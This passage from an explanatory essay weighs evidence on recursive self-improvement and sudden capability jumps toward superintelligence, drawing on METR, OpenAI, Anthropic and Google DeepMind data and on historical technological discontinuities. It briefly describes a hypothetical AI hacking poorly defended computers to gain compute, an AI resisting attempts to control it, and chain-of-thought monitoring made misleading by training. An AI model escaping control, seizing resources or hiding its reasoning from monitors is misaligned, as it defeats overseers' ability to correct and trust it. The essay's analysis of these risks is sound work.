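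Research also needs computing power for experiments, and coding agents don't supply that. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, suggests that research speed rises as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Applying both formulas in turn, with compute unchanged, gives these results:

| Rise in code | Rise in a researcher's output | Rise in research speed |
|---|---|---|
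| 4.4× (the eightfold figure, adjusted for wordier code) | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 8× (second quarter of 2026) | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 45× (third quarter of 2026) | 6.7× | 2.8× |

The last row is a reason to doubt the method. Code output grew more than fivefold in a quarter, allowing for slightly different baselines, but it is hard to believe that research sped up by over half in the same three months. More likely, a growing share of the new code is worth little.

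Capability growth depends on more than the speed of research. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory that works twice as fast won't keep improving its models twice as fast. It can also improve them without better research, by training them on more chips. It is therefore better to measure capability directly than to infer it from code.

Anthropic also estimates that in August 2026 its AI did 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised only at a high level, up from 1% in March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The effect on speed may still be small. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps with the remaining 74%, and the 26% figure doesn't include that help.

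### How long a task AI can finish alone

Time horizon is a more direct test of ability. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

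Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year. This is ordinary exponential growth, which can be explained without a feedback loop. But the doubling time has shortened, which may be a sign of a loop. Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time was roughly seven months in the early years of the series and has been about three since 2024.

A new training method could also explain the change, without AI having done any of the research. AI developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and laboratories have put in the most effort. Progress on another test, which gives models no external tools,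 did not speed up in the same way.

The individual estimates are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model. The trend across many models is more reliable, but METR's tasks remain tidier than most real work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of real two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

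In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to criticize forecasts based on time horizons. Naam estimated that AI could complete tasks 80% of the time if they were no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks had suggested lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in research, and that the gap is growing.

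The first conclusion seems right, although the size of the gap depends on the required success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of nearly three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's best figure. METR had allowed for a gap of up to tenfold because it bases task lengths on how long generally skilled people take, and an expert on the particular problem would be faster. At 80%, the gap is much wider because success on real tasks falls slowly with length. In October, success dropped only 11 percentage points when task length doubled. At that rate, raising success from 46% to 80% means halving the task length about three times, from three hours to about twenty minutes, which is close to Naam's number.

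The second conclusion is less certain. In both of OpenAI's bands, success rose by about 22 points in seven months. If success falls by 10 or 11 points each time task length doubles, that gain equals about two doublings, or one every three to three and a half months, which is as fast as METR's trend. This estimate comes from a straight line through four numbers, so it is weak evidence. Naam finds much slower growth at the 80% level between June and October. Both findings can be true if agents are getting much better at long tasks but still fail fairly often at short ones.

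That pattern makes a runaway loop less likely in the near term, because someone has to catch the failures. If reliability follows the same trend with a lag, the pattern would only delay such a loop. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's pace.

### Has progress itself become faster?

The most detailed attempt to measure this acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, algorithms, computing power and headcount, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

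The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the company's models, including several unreleased ones, have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

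The last figure may mean that Anthropic's early scores understated its models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Naam adds that in the public record much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, which a company can do only once. METR also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would favour the higher estimate.

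METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The argument is largely by elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a wave of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but would not explain why it has lasted. METR does think that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

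Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out research compute, which is used for experiments before the final models are trained. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more research compute, and part of the speedup then comes from that compute. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, this could happen if labour and research compute grow in step, because labour then contributes 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

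AI's share of the speedup matters for the feedback loop. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. At 44%, the figure is about 1.4, and sustaining the acceleration depends on buying ever more chips, which takes money and factories.

Anthropic's staff think that AI helps them far more than any of this implies. In informal polls that METR collected, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said of an earlier model a few months before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely for the models of April 2026. A gain that large would mean that Anthropic would be equally willing to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead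 do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

There are good reasons to discount such polls. In METR's experiment of early 2025, programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had actually slowed them down by about as much. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Still, answers that double in a few months probably reflect some change, though its size is unknown.

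The weakest point of the November assessment is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic has all the data and is still unsure, which suggests that full publication would not settle the matter.

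Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of pace attributable to AI as a warning threshold. Its public risk report of August 2026 called AI's effect significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

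Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

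A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about newer results. Also, if ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to stay on trend, and AI may now supply the increase. AI could then be doing much of the work while the index rises in a straight line.

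A steady index is therefore poor evidence that AI contributes little, and better evidence that the loop at Google DeepMind isn't yet strong enough to accelerate progress by itself. It also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers together. Like Anthropic's figures, it shows that we can infer little from the share of code that AI writes.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, this might be a single step up, after which the company makes two years of progress every year, or the start of a process in which the pace doubles every year. Over five years, the single step would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate, and yearly doubling would bring 62. After one year the two look the same. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence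 within a year if the acceleration compounds. A year of data with one change in the trend can't show that it does, although METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

Chan and colleagues try to fill the gap with a calculation, starting with the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas a leading company employs a few thousand people. This assumes that AI good enough to replace an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's AI.

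Whether such a workforce would speed up or slow down depends on whether the returns parameter is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for three areas of AI research in 2025, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of their estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

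The calculation is clear and easy to check, but it is less reliable than it looks. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, where progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains attributed to research may be due to larger computers, because the estimates come from years when computing power was growing very fast. They also leave shortages of compute and data out of the calculation.

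The average estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because researchers duplicate one another's work, so one would expect less than a doubling. If doubling them exactly doubled the speed of progress and the returns parameter stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17, which would still be an explosion by the paper's definition.

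The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a more sceptical view, based on spending data. According to a summary of their work on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress costs more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam writes that in their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though how much of it came from AI remains an open question.

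Rising costs make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out, because AI might add research effort faster than research gets harder. Spending figures can't show whether it does, because they combine salaries with chips. If AI labour becomes very cheap, each advance could take more research yet cost less. The cost of chips is a harder constraint to overcome.

Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. The argument rested on diminishing returns, the growing need for money and compute, AI's ability to automate only short stretches of research, and the lack of any acceleration up to then. METR's assessment has since weakened the last point, at least for Anthropic. The other points still stand, and they concern how strong the feedback loop is, not whether it exists. A July calibration by Cunningham and colleagues also found the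 feedback too weak to sustain itself.

Noahpinion reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this will change quickly. In mathematics and programming contests, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. Patel argues that AI research is similar, since one can test whether a change improves a model. This is plausible for small experiments, but less so for ideas that can be tested only in expensive training runs lasting months, which are the ones that compute bottlenecks would affect.

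Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) offers the most useful way to sort the evidence, dividing the loop into three links. More capable AI adds research labour, more labour adds to total research effort (which also depends on compute), and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson also worked on Forethought's estimates and on the paper by Chan and colleagues.

METR's findings bear most strongly on the first link, where Davidson now thinks the loop is much stronger than he had believed. On the second link, the findings count against the view that a shortage of compute cancels any gain in labour, because progress had accelerated and the growth of compute had not. Tadepalli's objection weakens this inference if the growth of research compute did accelerate. A shortage could also still set in later, once AI labour is far more plentiful. Davidson's view of the third link has changed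 least. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, the same research effort yields only slightly more progress than he had thought.

In Good's argument, a machine that surpasses people at everything designs a better one, and each step is at least as productive as the last. The evidence of 2026 shows that the first condition is stronger than necessary, because AI that is still worse than people at much of research, and mostly works as their assistant, can already speed up the making of its successor. Whether the steps stay productive depends on the second and third links when AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, and no laboratory has yet been in that position. Davidson thinks the steps may or may not stay productive, but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop then fades.

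## The argument that capability jumps at a threshold

Superintelligence could arrive abruptly even without AI improving AI. Progress led by people could bring a system to a point where one more small change enormously increases what it can do. Forecasters who had extended the earlier trend would miss this discontinuity. Writers who take this possibility seriously cite nuclear chain reactions, the evolution of humans from apes, the power of single insights, and computing power and data that go unused until someone learns how to use them.

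### Fermi's reactor

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions each fission causes.

If k is below 1, every chain dies out. One fission leads to 1 + k + k² + … fissions in all, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 10 fissions when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and about 1,700 when it is 0.9994. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Fermi saw both behaviours in one day. He had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the pile in stages, and after each stage the radiation rose and levelled off a little higher than before. When k reached 1.0006, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until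 Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The difference between 0.9994 and 1.0006 is about a tenth of one per cent. Applied to AI, the argument has three steps: some systems have a threshold at which a small change in one quantity completely alters the outcome; AI is such a system, and developers are approaching its threshold; so a small improvement could have an enormous effect. The reactor is evidence only for the first step, and Yudkowsky has mostly been careful about this. When he used the example again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), he added in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended". He also named two differences. Neutrons do the same thing over and over, whereas a programmer has to invent a new improvement each time. And uranium does not try to push the control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals of its own might resist attempts to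 control it.

The comparison also doesn't show how fast AI would improve. In Fermi's pile, 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only once they arrived. Had k been 1.0006 for the neutrons released immediately, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. So k determines whether growth sustains itself, but it does not by itself set the pace. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 essay, makes this its main objection to the reactor model. The objection is fair, because Yudkowsky, in a passage that Luuk quotes, had expected self-improvement past the critical point to reach superintelligence in "weeks or less", and that estimate needs a basis other than the reactor.

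Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Readers who commented on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that he could do so because he had a precise theory of neutrons, and that Yudkowsky had no such theory of intelligence. Without one, nobody can say that AI has a threshold or that the next advance is safe. The closest thing to a measured k for AI is about 0.6, from Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration of the feedback loop.

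### From ape to human

The evolutionary argument at least concerns intelligence. It runs as follows:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species still have broadly similar brains.
2. Humans can nevertheless do vastly more than chimpanzees can.
3. So, somewhere on the way to human intelligence, modest changes to a brain brought an enormous gain in ability.
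4. AI development could pass through a similar point.

Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) puts the human brain at about three times the size expected for a primate as large as us, and the prefrontal cortex at about six times. If intelligence needed exponentially more hardware for each equal step, as a brute-force chess program does, these ratios would be far too small to explain the difference in intelligence between humans and other primates. In an earlier book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they compare themselves with one another. The whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. An AI that moved steadily along that longer range would pass through the human part quickly, and human observers would see a leap.

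Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion. A few million years is enough time for many adaptations, so the gain may have come from a cascade, in which one change made the next more likely, rather than from a single last piece. He guessed that apes that could model one another's minds came to model their own, which made language possible. Language then led to politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He also noted that the evolution of human intelligence is a single example, produced by a process very unlike engineering.

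Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most influential reply. As *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* relates it, the evolutionary story ignores what natural selection optimised for, which was survival and reproduction. Chimpanzees are useless at engineering because they were never selected for it, not because millions of years of selection for it had failed. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful performance at every stage, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should already be able to do a good deal of paid work.

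This prediction has held up well. AI systems in 2026 are still worse than experts at much of research, but they already write most of the code at several leading laboratories. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to criticise Christiano's reply, but he ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

Two further points weaken the third premise. First, people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of the species' history, and *Why AI may not foom* observes that they could not build anything like what their educated descendants can. Much of the gap between chimpanzees and engineers is therefore accumulated knowledge, and a language model gets a large share of that during training. Second, a threefold increase in hardware, which is a big event in evolution, is a small one in AI. Developers have increased the computing power used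 to train a leading model more than a thousandfold since 2019, which amounts to more than six triplings. Models got much better over that period, but no single tripling produced a jump like the one from a chimpanzee to Einstein. A threshold might still lie ahead, but crossing it would have to take something other than a modest increase in computing power.

### One missing insight

Capability could jump when someone finds a missing idea. Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. If today's systems lack one such idea, finding it might suddenly improve their performance across that whole range. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates. It also describes how a jump could happen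 without a great idea. If a mind works well only when each of its many components is good enough, fixing the last poor component, even by an ordinary method, could make the whole system work well.

Hanson doubted that intelligence has many such secrets left. In reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 post, he wrote that insights vary enormously in scope, probably following something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large. He thought a capable AI would depend on getting a great many details right, and would be a collection of tools built and improved by thousands of people, with no single tool mattering very much. This describes most engineering well. But a power law fits awkwardly with gradualism, because in many such distributions the few largest items make up much of the total. Hanson's view gives reason to doubt that a giant insight will come in any given year, but not that one will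 come eventually.

High-temperature superconductors are probably the best real example of a sudden jump. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below some temperature. By 1957 physicists had a theory that they took to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, a limit that no known material had clearly exceeded. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, the next year a related one that worked above 90, and by 1988 the record was about 125. The 1987 material was 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. One discovery had opened a family of materials that nobody had thought to search. Even here, though, the weaker 1986 ceramic came a year before the big jump.

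### Overhang

An overhang is a resource that has built up faster than anyone can use it, so that one advance could make all of it usable. In 2008 the obvious candidate was hardware. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while processors then ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky inferred that computers were already fast enough for thought and lacked only the right algorithm. Once somebody found it, he argued, high-grade thinking would run at computer speed from the start.

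Yudkowsky's other example was an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make a moderately clever AI ten times as fast. The planned changes would then take five years, which is much faster but not overnight. To get a sharper jump, he had to add feedback, since every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware.

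The argument depends on idle hardware, and there is less of it than there used to be. AI is now the main reason anyone buys the most advanced chips, and the leading developers compete for them, so a new algorithm would have to displace other AI work. Some overhang remains, because the computers that train a leading model can afterwards run many copies of it. And if developers stopped training larger models for some years while factories kept making chips, the stock of unused computing power would grow again, and whoever resumed training could take a much larger step than usual.

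Data could form an overhang too. Yudkowsky thought that people use their experimental results inefficiently, and a better mind might draw conclusions from the existing literature that scientists have missed. In a similar case in Luuk's simulations, where an agent starts with 70% of the relevant knowledge and meets no false leads, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. When false leads outnumbered real ones by nine to one, it finished over eight times as fast. The model is very simple, but the contrast makes sense. If the answers were easy to read off from existing data, ordinary researchers would already have most of them. A data overhang worth worrying about has to consist of conclusions that are hard to distinguish from many plausible wrong ones.

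### Would a weaker version come first?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made a general case against a jump that applies to all of these arguments. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would produce economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better one. Superintelligence will therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors have already transformed. People call this the slow-takeoff view, but the name is misleading because the growth Christiano has in mind is very fast by any historical standard.

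In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that there had indeed been an almost-critical nuclear pile an hour before the critical one. This is a good reply to half of the argument, because knowing that a worse version comes first doesn't tell us how long before. The interval depends on how fast developers are improving their systems, and at the pace of 2026 a "slightly worse" system might be a few months older.

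The other half of Christiano's argument is that the worse version has almost as much effect. This is true of most products. A car with 90% of another car's speed does nearly everything the faster one does. But a reactor with a k of 0.9994 is useless as a power station. For most work so far, AI has resembled the car, since each generation of models has found customers, including among AI researchers. It could resemble the reactor in tasks where partial success is worth nothing.

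Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the classic arguments for discontinuity in 2020, including in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Garfinkel thought most of them assumed a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI matters little until a single system becomes generally intelligent. They gave few reasons to rule out a smooth expansion, in which AI gradually takes on more tasks and longer ones. Garfinkel also thought the supporting analogies were too loose to be strong evidence. Developments since then have clearly supported Garfinkel's doubts about the "brain in a box" scenario, because AI has already become important before any jump to superintelligence.

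*How far can AI jump* suggests that part of the older intuition may come from a mistake. Human-level AI would be far beyond the technology of the time, but that doesn't mean anyone will get there in one leap. Inventing it tomorrow would take such a leap, which is mostly a reason to think that nobody will invent it that soon.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the main attempt to find out how often technologies jump. AI Impacts collected cases that looked like sudden progress, found historical data for 38 trends, and measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a hundred years' progress in five, which is a 95-year discontinuity. A discontinuity counted as large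 if it was at least a century of progress at the old rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and the superconductor of 1987. Many famous inventions did not make the list, including penicillin, which produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, after a thousand years in which explosives had improved perhaps fourfold, but they did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

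Averaged over the trends, a large robust discontinuity occurred about once in a thousand years, so the base rate for one in a given trend in a given decade is about 1%. That is the relevant figure for whether some measure of AI will jump in the next ten years. But such jumps are big and account for about 14% of all the progress in the data, so 14% is closer to the base rate for technology crossing a particular level, such as superintelligence, in a jump.

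Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A member of the survey team confirmed in a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities* that the results are not evidence of how common jumps are overall.

For AI, the yardstick has the opposite fault and can miss large jumps. If some measure doubles every six months, a hundred years of progress is 200 doublings, or a factor of about 10^60, and no invention will produce that in one step. Even a ten-year discontinuity would mean a millionfold jump. An advance that put AI four years ahead of trend would be a 256-fold gain, and the survey would not count it. AI Impacts found no substantial discontinuity in either of the AI trends it examined, computer chess and image recognition. That is some evidence that progress is smooth, but the survey could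 have missed a jump large enough to matter a great deal.

The survey is more useful for showing how jumps come about. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners would average in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes improved steadily in both speed and range for the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when a plane with enough range crossed about four times as fast as any ship. The same thing happened with missiles in 1957.

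This seems to me the most persuasive form of the threshold argument.

The argument requires only two abilities that improve at different rates and a task that needs both, so it doesn't depend on analogies with atoms or apes. AI already works much faster than people and in many copies at once, but it often lacks the reliability to finish a long task without help. When it becomes reliable enough for some kind of work, it will do that work quickly and in many copies from the start. Grace adds that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957, and tracking an AI's speed and reliability should make a similar jump predictable.

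Whether a record is a jump at all can depend on the curve one draws. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, heading for infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. (Shipbuilders then took some forty years to exceed it.)

### Sudden abilities in language models

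In 2022 many researchers thought they had found thresholds in AI itself. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. When they plotted scores against the computing power used in training, many curves stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

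A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored the same arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the apparent cases in a large collection of tests. They could also make abilities appear to emerge in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

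The effect is easy to reproduce with a task of 20 steps that must all be right, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

An improvement from 0.80 to 0.85 raises success on the task by less than three percentage points, while an equally large improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 24. Someone who sees only the right-hand column sees little change and then a large jump.

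The reply explains where many of the jumps come from, but the jumps are still real. A proof with one false step is not a proof, and a program that almost runs is no use. For such tasks, the all-or-nothing scores in the right-hand column matter more. The smooth scores in the left-hand column can give warning, but only to people who know beforehand which quantity to track, and Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smoother measures after the jumps had been reported.

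In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks each copy either learned the general method or did not, with little in between, and the share of copies that succeeded rose smoothly with model size. A developer who can afford only one very large training run would then see a real jump, and changing the scoring rule would not remove it. The same year, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, and tested only whether they could carry it out over many steps. Small gains in accuracy per step again produced large gains in the length of task they could complete. But accuracy also fell as a task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Models that reasoned before each step largely avoided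 this.

Real research tasks are more forgiving than the simple table assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks twice as long. If every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, they would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks (0.46 squared). Agents can presumably recover from some errors, and some long tasks are easy throughout. For the same reasons, success should rise more gradually than the table implies as models improve. METR's time horizons are consistent with this, having grown exponentially rather than in jumps.

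### Mathematics as a test

AI has improved fastest in mathematics, where tasks are close to all-or-nothing. In 2021 the best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score a year on. They predicted about 13%, but a Google model reached 50%, roughly the score they had expected in 2025. Most of them had thought such a result very improbable.

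The next steps were about as large. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that a model trained to reason at length solved 74% of the problems in a hard American qualifying exam, up from 12% for its predecessor. A Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and systems from both companies reached gold in 2025. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

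By AI Impacts' standard, this was not a discontinuity, because three years is well short of ten. But it was far above trend by the standard of the people who had studied the trend and made numerical estimates. Even Yudkowsky and Christiano, who bet on the Olympiad gold, both thought it would probably come later. The 2024 result also looks like the effect of a single insight, because training models to reason at length changed the rate of progress in mathematics and programming much more than elsewhere. Here too, a weaker version of the insight had come first, as researchers had known since 2022 that models do better at mathematics if they write out their steps.

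Overhang partly explains the Navier–Stokes result. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent working continuously for a hundred years. No human team could have put that much work into one problem in four days, but OpenAI could because the computers were already there. An agent good enough to contribute to such a proof was available in thousands of copies from its first week.

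How sudden this seemed depended on what people were watching. A mathematician who counted famous open problems solved by AI would have seen none for decades, then one of the most famous. Someone who followed the contest results had seen a silver medal 26 months earlier and a gold 14 months earlier. Those results showed that AI was improving quickly at the same kind of work, though not when it would solve such a problem. That was much more warning than someone watching Fermi's pile would have had without doing the calculation.

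## The argument that it could be built unintentionally

A capability can jump, to the surprise of every forecaster, at a company that was trying for exactly that and recognises it at once. The argument for unintended arrival has a different starting point, the way developers make AI systems:

1. Training adjusts billions of numbers to raise a score, and nobody writes the resulting abilities in.
2. So developers learn what a model can do only by testing it.
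3. Tests miss things.
4. So a system could pass a dangerous level before anyone knows.

### Growing a model

Kraus explains that engineers build a language model by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. Over months, a fairly simple algorithm works through trillions of words and keeps adjusting the numbers so that the model's output scores better. The finished numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. An engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can work out from 500 billion weights how a model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares, who call such systems "grown, not crafted", compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

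The comparison understates how much control the engineers have. They choose the data, the score and the size of the model, and Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try some clever test cases and make changes. A dog breeder is perhaps a fairer comparison than a parent. Breeders mostly get the traits they select for, but they sometimes get unwanted ones too, such as bad hips.

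Developers often don't know which of their choices produced which result. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, by a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to the initial training on text and the later training on example answers. Reinforcement learning seemed to matter much less. The team called this surprising, even though it was studying its own company's model.

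An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues the opposite, that computers have become more transparent than ever because anyone can open a chatbot's "thinking" display and read how it interprets an instruction. Written reasoning is useful, and Google describes monitoring it as one of its most effective safety techniques. But the reasoning is also a product of training, and a mistake at Google has shown that training can make it misleading.

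### Details and the general level

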